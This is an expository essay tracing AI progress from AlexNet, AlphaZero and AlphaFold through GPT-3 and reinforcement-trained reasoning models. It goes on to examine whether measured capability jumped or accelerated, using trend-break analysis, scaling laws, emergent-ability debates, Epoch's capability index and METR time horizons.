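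Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Five of its layers are convolutional, meaning they pass small filters over the whole picture, and each filter responds to one pattern wherever it occurs. Early filters pick out edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine these into larger shapes. The network learns all its filters in training, so nobody has to specify what each class looks like. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the network's five best guesses missed the right class for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

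Researchers at the contest's workshop argued about how far this success would carry over to other tasks. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) settled much of the argument by applying the same design to object detection, which requires finding each object in a picture as well as naming it. The system first proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. It resizes each region to a fixed size and runs it through the network, which converts it into 4,096 numbers. A simple classifier for each kind of object then uses these numbers to decide whether the region contains that object.

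Girshick's group took the network, already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on the much smaller set of pictures available for detection. It scored 54 per cent on a standard benchmark, compared with 33 per cent for a highly tuned older method. Fine-tuning added 8 points in their experiments. The researchers also looked for the pictures that most strongly activated individual parts of the network, and found that some parts responded to people, some to text and others to textures. These features are useful for far more than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes.

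In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) took a network of similar design, trained only on ImageNet, and added a simple classifier for each new task without fine-tuning the network. The table compares their best results with those of the best methods that used no deep network. The first row gives average precision and the others give accuracy, all in per cent.

| Task | Best older method | ImageNet features and a simple classifier |
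|---|---|---|
| Objects in cluttered photographs (20 kinds) | 71.1 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes (67 kinds) | 64.0 | 69.0 |
| Bird species (200) | 56.8 | 61.8 |
| Flowers (102 kinds) | 80.7 | 86.8 |

The older methods for birds and flowers also had help that the network did without, such as labels for the parts of a bird's body. The network's learning carried over to a range of tasks six years before GPT-3, which weakens any claim that language models were the first systems to do this. But each new task needed its own labelled pictures (almost 6,000 for the birds) and its own classifier, and the result was always a judgement about a picture.

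AlexNet's method of training large neural networks on graphics chips carried over to more tasks than its learned image features did. The method later succeeded at playing Go, predicting protein structures and generating text. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors, also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Lyre describes how AlphaGo learned in two stages. It first studied millions of human moves until it could recommend moves much as an expert would, then improved by playing against itself. In its second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move broke a long-standing rule of good play and soon proved crucial. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not study human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it was about as strong as the version that had beaten Lee, and it later defeated AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

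AlphaZero uses the same idea for other games. Its network takes a position and gives two outputs, a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of the final result (v), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then plays out many continuations in simulation, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. The search spends most of its time on the best moves, and the share of time it gives each one forms an improved set of probabilities (π). AlphaZero picks its moves from these, plays the game to the end and records the result (z). Training then reduces this loss:

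loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

If the network estimated 0.2 for a position and went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The search finds better moves than the network does alone, the network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better network, so no human games are needed.

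Starting from random weights, AlphaZero overtook the champion programs Stockfish at chess after four hours and Elmo at shogi after less than two. It overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after eight hours. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its training games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers objected that the match settings handicapped Stockfish. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

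Silver and colleagues' AlphaZero used the same algorithm and network design, and nearly the same settings, for all three games, which no earlier champion program could have done. But they trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero had to start learning each game from random moves, whereas a chess player who takes up Go can at least read the rules and already knows what it means to sacrifice something now for an advantage later.

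The method was also used outside board games. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search for faster matrix multiplication as a single-player game. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices in binary arithmetic with 47 multiplications instead of 49. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes a less closely related method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, where researchers tried to keep the magnetic field in a fusion reactor from tearing and letting plasma escape. They trained one network on experimental data to predict pressure and tearing, then used its predictions to score a second network as it learned by reinforcement to adjust the field.

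In each case, specialists had to define fixed moves and an exact score for the problem, and build or train a simulator for it. Most human work doesn't come in this form. AlphaZero was broad as a method, since the same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, but each trained network could play only one of them.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence, and evolution provides one of its main clues. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together in related species, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in only one of them would spoil the fit. AlphaFold 2 compares many related sequences, uses attention to work out which positions affect each other, and then places the atoms in space. It learned from about 170,000 structures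 that laboratories had already determined.

In the 2020 round of the main contest for protein structure prediction, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is considered comparable with laboratory methods. DeepMind later used it to predict structures for some 200 million proteins. The same weights work for proteins from bacteria, plants and people, so the system generalises very well within this problem, but it can't do any other task. DeepMind built and trained a successor, AlphaFold 3, even for the related problem of predicting the structures of proteins bound to DNA or drug molecules.

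In 2019, Lyre listed the first AlphaFold, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, as remarkable steps towards general AI. The three systems came from the same developer and had similar names, but their methods had less in common. AlphaFold did not learn by playing against itself, and none of the systems could use what another had learned. AlphaFold 2 earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry despite having almost no breadth, which shows that breadth isn't a measure of scientific value.

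### GPT-3 and tasks set in a prompt

An early hint that language might be different came in 2017, when Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The New Atlantis recounts that the network became excellent at telling whether a review was positive, although nobody had designed it to do that. Judging a review's mood helps predict its text because angry reviews continue differently from happy ones.

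OpenAI tested how far this effect could go with GPT-3. Between 2018 and 2020, as Manning recalls, developers usually fine-tuned a pretrained language model for each job, much as Girshick's group had fine-tuned an image network. This typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, according to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They instead put a few examples into the text that GPT-3 had to continue, a technique called few-shot prompting. In one of their tasks, the model has to restore words whose last letters have moved to the front. A short prompt for it might look like this:

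```
Restore each word.
engard = garden
owwind = window
georan = orange
lebott =
```

GPT-3 treats this like any other text and predicts what comes next. In each finished line, the right side is the left side with its first two letters moved to the end. A model that picks up the pattern gives "bottle" a high probability, without any change to its weights. If the user replaces these lines with English sentences and their French translations, the model translates using the same weights.

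The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests that Brown and colleagues chose for being unlikely to appear often in GPT-3's training data.

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move letters back ("lyinevitab" to "inevitably") | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Remove inserted symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Reverse a word ("stcejbo" to "objects") | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
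| Analogies from a college entrance test | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

College applicants had averaged 57 per cent on the analogies. The scrambled-word tasks are the best evidence that GPT-3 could learn a task from a prompt as well as recognise one, because it could hardly do them without examples. This evidence isn't conclusive, since extra examples also clarify what the user wants. The arithmetic results are more useful for judging whether GPT-3 was only recalling answers. It got 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions right, but a search of its training text found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems. Some of its mistakes came from not carrying a 1, which suggests that it was calculating the answers.

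Adapting AlexNet to a new task required labelled pictures and more training, and adapting AlphaZero required a simulator and a new network. GPT-3 needed only a few lines of text, and the person writing them didn't need to know how to program. Size mattered as well as the kind of training. A smaller version of GPT-3, with 13 billion weights, got even two-digit additions right only half the time.

GPT-3 was broader than the earlier milestones, which had been superhuman at narrow tasks, but it was mediocre at most of what it did. It often did worse than models fine-tuned for a single task. It was barely better than chance on a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and it got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right.

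### How reasoning models are trained

Self-play had already taken narrow systems far beyond human ability, and reasoning models apply the same kind of trial and reward to a broad one. Developers first combined reinforcement learning with language models to make them pleasant to use, rewarding the answers people preferred. This training did not always make the models more capable. The New Atlantis reports that GPT-4 scored 90 per cent on a microeconomics examination before the training and 77 per cent after it, though the two versions were about equal across a wide range of tests. Because people can prefer a wrong answer, developers train reasoning models with automatic checks wherever they can.

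In reinforcement learning, as *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains, a model learns from what it writes itself instead of from a fixed collection of text. One round of the training goes like this:

1. The developers choose a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a piece of software with tests.
2. The model writes several complete solutions. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the solutions differ.
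3. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem.
5. It then makes the tokens in better-than-average solutions more probable and those in the others less probable, and the process repeats with new problems.

DeepSeek used the following formula for the fourth step when it trained R1-Zero:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

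Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody grades the steps in between, but if solutions that double-check a result are right more often, double-checking gradually becomes more common. If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

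The model therefore has to succeed some of the time before this training can help. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* examines this dependence with a simple puzzle, deciding whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a quick guess is right only half the time. Working along the row one bit at a time is easy and always gives the right answer. If worked solutions are rare in the training text, a model trained only on prediction needs an enormous amount of data or computation to master the puzzle, while a model that is then trained with reinforcement learning can master it without that much.

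A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model works through the row in 5 per cent of its answers and guesses in the rest, half of which are correct. If training keeps only the correct answers, the share of worked solutions rises from 5 per cent to 5 ÷ (5 + 47.5), or 9.5 per cent. It reaches 17.4 per cent in the second round and about 63 per cent in the fifth. If the share started at 0 per cent, it would stay there. For a simplified type of model, the paper proves that the method works efficiently as long as the share of worked solutions in the original text isn't exponentially small in the length of the row.

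More computation keeps improving performance for a long time. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes log-linear improvement over long reinforcement learning runs, so each doubling of training adds about the same gain. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a trained model can also do better with more computation per answer, either by reasoning longer or by making several attempts. Lambert credits these two developments with a massive step in performance from the end of 2024.

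In the 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Yao writes that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", because one recipe now covers software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, operating a computer with mouse and keyboard, and answering long questions. Yao adds that most researchers would have laughed at the idea a year earlier. Creative writing has no answer that a program can check, so the recipe evidently isn't limited to problems like the row of bits, although rewards for writing still depend on a person's taste or another model's ratings.

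### Experience as the decisive ingredient

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). The paper argues that the most important source of progress will be what agents learn from their own actions, and that imitating human text will come to look like a passing phase.

Part of their argument is that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data in mathematics, programming and science that is good enough to improve a strong model. Even an unlimited supply of human text would not include theorems that nobody has discovered. An agent, however, can keep generating new experience, which gets better as the agent does. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was, and these games led to strategies that changed how people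 play chess and Go.

Silver and Sutton also object to rewards that depend on human opinion. An expert who judges an experiment before it is run may reject a good idea because it is unfamiliar, and an agent trained on such judgements will learn to avoid it. They would instead measure results, such as the tensile strength of a new material or a student's exam marks. A user could still set the goal. If somebody asks to get fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward and adjust how much each one counts based on the user's feedback.

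Silver and Sutton's most ambitious claim is that human language is unlikely to be the best medium for thought. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved on from each set of ideas by testing it against the world, so an agent that only imitates current human reasoning would inherit current mistakes. Silver and Sutton expect agents that learn from experience to discover more efficient ways of thinking, which may not use any human language.

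Silver and Sutton concede that language made AI broad. Reinforcement learning had mastered poker, StarCraft II, a racing game and the cooling of data centres, but such agents never moved from simulations with one exact reward to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Human text supplied the generality they lacked. Silver and Sutton want to "reconcile" that generality with AlphaZero's capacity for discovery. They deny that language can take AI far beyond what people already know.

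The standard reply is that reinforcement learning worked on a broad range of tasks only when it started from a language model. If a model with random weights chose from a list of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token solution would be 1 in 10^50. In practice it would never earn a reward, so it would never improve. AlphaZero avoided this problem because even random play produces some wins and losses. On most other tasks random behaviour achieves nothing, but pretraining makes success common enough for a model to learn from rewards. Yao similarly concludes that the prior knowledge in a language model turned out to matter more than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm.

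*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) likewise attributes the wide use of language agents to the knowledge they gain in pretraining and the flexibility of language as an interface. It also says that reinforcement learning for real-world agents was still very difficult, partly because few real tasks have rewards as clear as those of Go. It proposes a method that lets an agent learn from the states its own actions lead to, without rewards.

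Language can also help an agent to learn from its mistakes. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt a task, look at the outcome, describe what had gone wrong and use that description to improve. Further training then made the improved behaviour part of the model. This raised performance over strong versions of ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 81 per cent in complex tasks with many steps and by up to 11 per cent in reasoning with tools. Unlike a reward of 0, a sentence can identify the step that caused a failure. These are the largest gains reported, not typical ones, but they are evidence against treating language as a temporary aid. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog essay of August 2026, makes the broader point that people learn much of what they know from each other's words, which an account built around reward leaves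 out.

Still, the reply depends heavily on history. For years, researchers trained agents without language in games and simulations, and the agents could do only narrow ranges of tasks. Nobody has trained such an agent at today's scale in a world as varied as the one people write about, so the earlier agents may have been narrow because their training environments were. The record suggests that pretraining on text gave existing systems their range and that reinforcement learning took them beyond ordinary human ability on some tasks within it, but it doesn't prove that text is the only possible starting point.

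### AlphaProof, a mixed case

Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in the Lean language. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Lean checked each attempt, so AlphaProof could learn from proofs that no person had checked.

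At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a second DeepMind system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

The thousandfold expansion supports Silver and Sutton, since AlphaProof learned mostly from its own work. But DeepMind built it by combining AlphaZero's algorithm with a pretrained language model, and used another language model to translate a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean for practice. AlphaProof therefore depended on human writing for its starting ability and many of its problems. Its output was as specialised as AlphaZero's, because it could only prove formal statements.

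A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores with reasoning models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. These general models had outperformed the specialized system at the task it was built for. In chess, however, language models were still much weaker than Stockfish.

### The Riemann proof and puzzles without words

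The Riemann proof that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 combines most of these methods. Claude is a general-purpose language model that also writes software and drafts letters, and Lean is an automatic check of the kind used to train AlphaProof. The original proof ran to 17 million lines, and a 76,000-line version followed five days later. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer.

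Silver and Sutton had listed new theorems among the discoveries that human data could not contain, and the proof supports that claim. It also counts against the view that a model trained on text can only rearrange what people have written. But it doesn't show how much text and experience each contributed. To extend 167 years of work on the hypothesis, a system needs the existing work, which is recorded in text, and must then find steps that nobody had written down. Mathematics also suits the method unusually well, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct, and no such program exists for a diagnosis or a business plan.

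ARC-AGI-3 tests a different kind of breadth, using interactive puzzles without words. Players see a grid of coloured squares and get no instructions. They must press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning and then win, usually over several levels that add new rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people could solve every puzzle when the test launched in March 2026, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

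In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it became the first model to reach 100 per cent, so the surrounding software accounted for almost 30 points. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. These puzzles are close to what Silver and Sutton mean by experience, because the player can learn the rules only by acting. However, the models that learned to solve them were language models, which can reason in words even though the puzzles contain no words.

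Better pretraining and practice on similar games may both have contributed to the rise. Fluency alone cannot explain it, because in March the leading models already wrote and conversed as well as educated people but failed at nearly all of these puzzles.

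## Whether measured progress jumped or sped up

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 looks like a jump, but nobody can say how large it was, because the test was released in March and has no earlier trend for comparison. To judge whether progress sped up, researchers need a measure that covers several years before an advance and some time after it.

### Jumps measured in years

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden advances. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in April 2020, gives the size of each as the number of years by which it beat the earlier trend:

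jump in years = (actual value − value the trend predicted) ÷ earlier progress per year

If a score has been rising by 2 points a year and a new system scores 30 points above the trend line, the jump equals 15 years of progress at the earlier rate (30 ÷ 2). Expressing jumps in years lets researchers compare fields that use different units, such as chess ratings and error rates.

For chess, AI Impacts used the year-end rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The ratings from 1984 to 2018 showed no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The list covers programs for ordinary computers, so it leaves out Deep Blue, which ran on special chips. But the listed programs improved steadily before and after 1997, when Deep Blue beat the best human player after decades of progress in computer chess.

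AlexNet beat the trend in the ImageNet contest, though by less than its reputation suggests. The contest's lowest error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, and the same drop again would have brought it to 23.4 per cent in 2012. AlexNet reached 15.3 per cent, which is 8.1 points lower and equal to a little over three years of progress at the earlier rate. This estimate is rough because the trend is based on only two earlier contests. AI Impacts also found that the jump was equal to less than ten years of progress.

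AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found much larger jumps in 15 of them, each equal to at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in message speed, and nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit of weight. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a century from a trend regular enough to make the break clear. The group had also picked technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps must be rarer in technology as a whole. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a coming milestone should expect it to fall fairly near its trend.

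Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on the metric and on the curve fitted to the earlier data. Nuclear weapons did not clearly increase explosive power per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the same history. Historic advances can also occur without a large jump. Penicillin, for example, caused no jump of more than ten years in the trend of American deaths from syphilis.

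Some inventions also changed the pace of later progress. Western Europe's output of books had been doubling every 104 years, and after the printing press it doubled every 43. By this measure, printing meets the half of the pace test that concerns faster progress, although people who compare language models with printing usually mean that change will be gradual.

AI Impacts last revised this work a month before OpenAI published GPT-3, and it includes no trend for language models.

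### Scaling laws

The best evidence that language models improved steadily comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as developers add computation, text or weights. For computation, the relationship is approximately:

loss = k × C^(−0.05)

C is the amount of computation, and k is a constant that depends on the text and the units. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, so the loss falls by about 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase removes 11 per cent of what remains. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation.

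The increment view rests mainly on this regularity. The curve has no kink where a model starts to write well or hold a conversation. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes the company's models as successive points on one line of progress. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn from examples in a prompt, GPT-3.5 could converse, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. On this account, ChatGPT was one stage in that progress, which the public happened to notice.

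But a scaling law relates loss to computation, whereas the pace test is about time. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, which by the formula would lower the loss by about 21 per cent. Josh You, an analyst quoted there, calculates that a hundredfold increase every two years would require companies to expand computing capacity tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. GPT-5, in 2025, used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. Under a smooth scaling law, progress is therefore smooth over the years only while spending keeps multiplying. A company that suddenly spends far more, or finds a better training method, can produce a sudden improvement while every model still lies on a smooth curve.

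The simple formula also leaves out the floor below which the loss cannot fall. This floor exists because a writer could have continued a text in more than one way, so nobody can predict every token. OpenAI doesn't know how low the floor is, and Pachocki expects that near it, small improvements in loss will bring larger gains in ability.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) argues that a model's abilities can change abruptly even while its loss falls smoothly. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In simple arithmetic, one of the paper's examples, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, and accuracy rose sharply from about 13 billion weights. If many abilities behave this way, language models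 could have crossed a threshold even though their loss fell steadily.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness comes mostly from the marking. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each token right with the same probability, and its errors are independent, then:

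chance of a fully correct answer = (accuracy per token)^(number of tokens)

If accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of getting every token right in a ten-token answer rises from 35 per cent (0.90^10) to 90 per cent (0.99^10). The effect is much stronger for longer answers.

| Accuracy per token | Success on 10 tokens | Success on 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | almost 0% |
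| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit on arithmetic, the sharp rise in scores became gradual. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

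This is a strong objection to inferring a sudden change inside the model from a sudden rise in its scores, but a weaker one to calling the jump real. A telephone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person, even if the other nine are correct. For anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, the rise from 35 to 90 per cent is what matters, however gradual its cause.

The same arithmetic applies to agents that work through many steps. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an OpenAI researcher attributes the feeling of sudden progress partly to lower error rates at each step, which made the tools reliable enough to be useful in practice. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, similarly described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as small improvements that crossed an "invisible capability line" and made much harder coding problems possible to solve.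 In the table's last column, cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works.

Later work also suggests that the scoring method isn't the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when scoring gave partial credit. Pachocki reports something similar at a much higher level of ability. He says OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

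Researchers can forecast the next model's loss fairly well, but they can't yet predict from it what the model will be able to do. This is a serious gap in the view that progress is incremental, because a model's abilities can still surprise forecasters even when its loss follows a smooth curve.

### The break at reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the broadest attempt to measure ability directly. The research group Epoch AI builds it from many benchmarks, because any single one soon becomes too easy. It works much as an examination board can compare pupils who sat different papers. For a related index of mathematics, Epoch AI gives this formula, and the ECI uses the same principle:

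chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If a is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, its chance is 73 per cent. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

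Epoch AI used data from September 2026 to fit one line to the record-setting models without reasoning training and another to those with it. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6.

AI Impacts' method converts that gap into years of progress at the older rate, which is 6.4 points a year unrounded. A gap of 4.7 points is therefore a jump of about nine months. That is small, and o1-mini's score of 136.6 was still within the range Epoch AI would have expected for the next ordinary model. The change of slope mattered much more. By June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, the older trend would have reached only about 144, so the best model was nearly three years ahead of the trend.

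In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether such a break was more than an accident of curve-fitting. A comment on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the usual objection that a line with a bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one. Epoch AI avoided this problem by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well each predicted the later part, mainly over the following six months.

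There was strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures: the ECI, the mathematics index and the length of tasks that models can complete. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. These lines showed a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

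A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in reinforcement learning. The steady trend could therefore mean that the acceleration is limited to skills that companies trained for. But WeirdML covers only about a year of models from before the break, too little to rule out a change.

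The three measures that show acceleration draw heavily on programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. They are therefore good evidence that progress sped up in work whose results can be checked, but much weaker evidence about legal advice or teaching. The measures also overlap in what they test, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

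The data are also not enough to identify a single cause, because within the same few months developers increased reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and let them use more computation for each answer. The division into reasoning and non-reasoning models is imperfect too. Another commenter on the METR trend points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning, was unusually good at software engineering, and that people suspected reinforcement learning was the reason.

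The spacing of the scale also depends on the assumptions in its formula, so the ten points from 120 to 130 may not represent the same amount of progress as the ten from 150 to 160. A score that rises twice as fast doesn't necessarily mean that usefulness is growing twice as fast.

### One acceleration or two

Some researchers saw another acceleration in late 2025. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI in Anthropic's research caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that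 METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning well.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. When the unreleased models are included, he writes, a faster rate of progress fits better.

The blogger nostalgebraist, on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a simpler explanation. The 2024 speed-up appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, and each company's pace roughly doubled only once. Anthropic's doubling in 2025 may therefore be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. If AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration everywhere, the overall frontier should have moved at about four times its original rate, but it did not.

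Epoch AI's scores fit the first part of this. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. These rates are based only on the end points of each period, and they don't show what caused the change. nostalgebraist's version needs only one cause for both breaks, which gives it an advantage until somebody finds evidence that distinguishes between the two versions.

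### The length of task that a model can finish

METR's index goes back further than the ECI and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a programmer a few seconds up to research problems that take experts about eight hours. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time and calls this the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon is likely to manage most ten-minute tasks and fail most ten-hour ones.

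The record begins with GPT-2 in 2019, so unlike the ECI it covers the years in which models became fluent. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a later update put the doubling time for models released since 2024 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the following horizons.

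| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came when language models were first attracting public attention. It multiplied the horizon by eight, or three doublings, which should take 21 months at seven months each. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, so the step took about 12 months and GPT-4 arrived about nine months early. Progress then slowed to a doubling about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, before speeding up to one about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6.

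The ECI shows the same pause. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model 13 months later scored only 127.6. This is some evidence of a small jump in early 2023, followed by a year of little progress at the frontier. The jump is far smaller than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts would count as a moderate discontinuity.

The newest figures are the least certain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. GPT-5.2, the previous leader, had a horizon of about 6 hours, so the interval is consistent with anything from no progress to an elevenfold gain in two months. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting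 harder to measure.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, as Lee points out, because they are self-contained and have a clear result that a program can check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work, and that the exaggeration is growing. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often the company's agents finish actual research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October.

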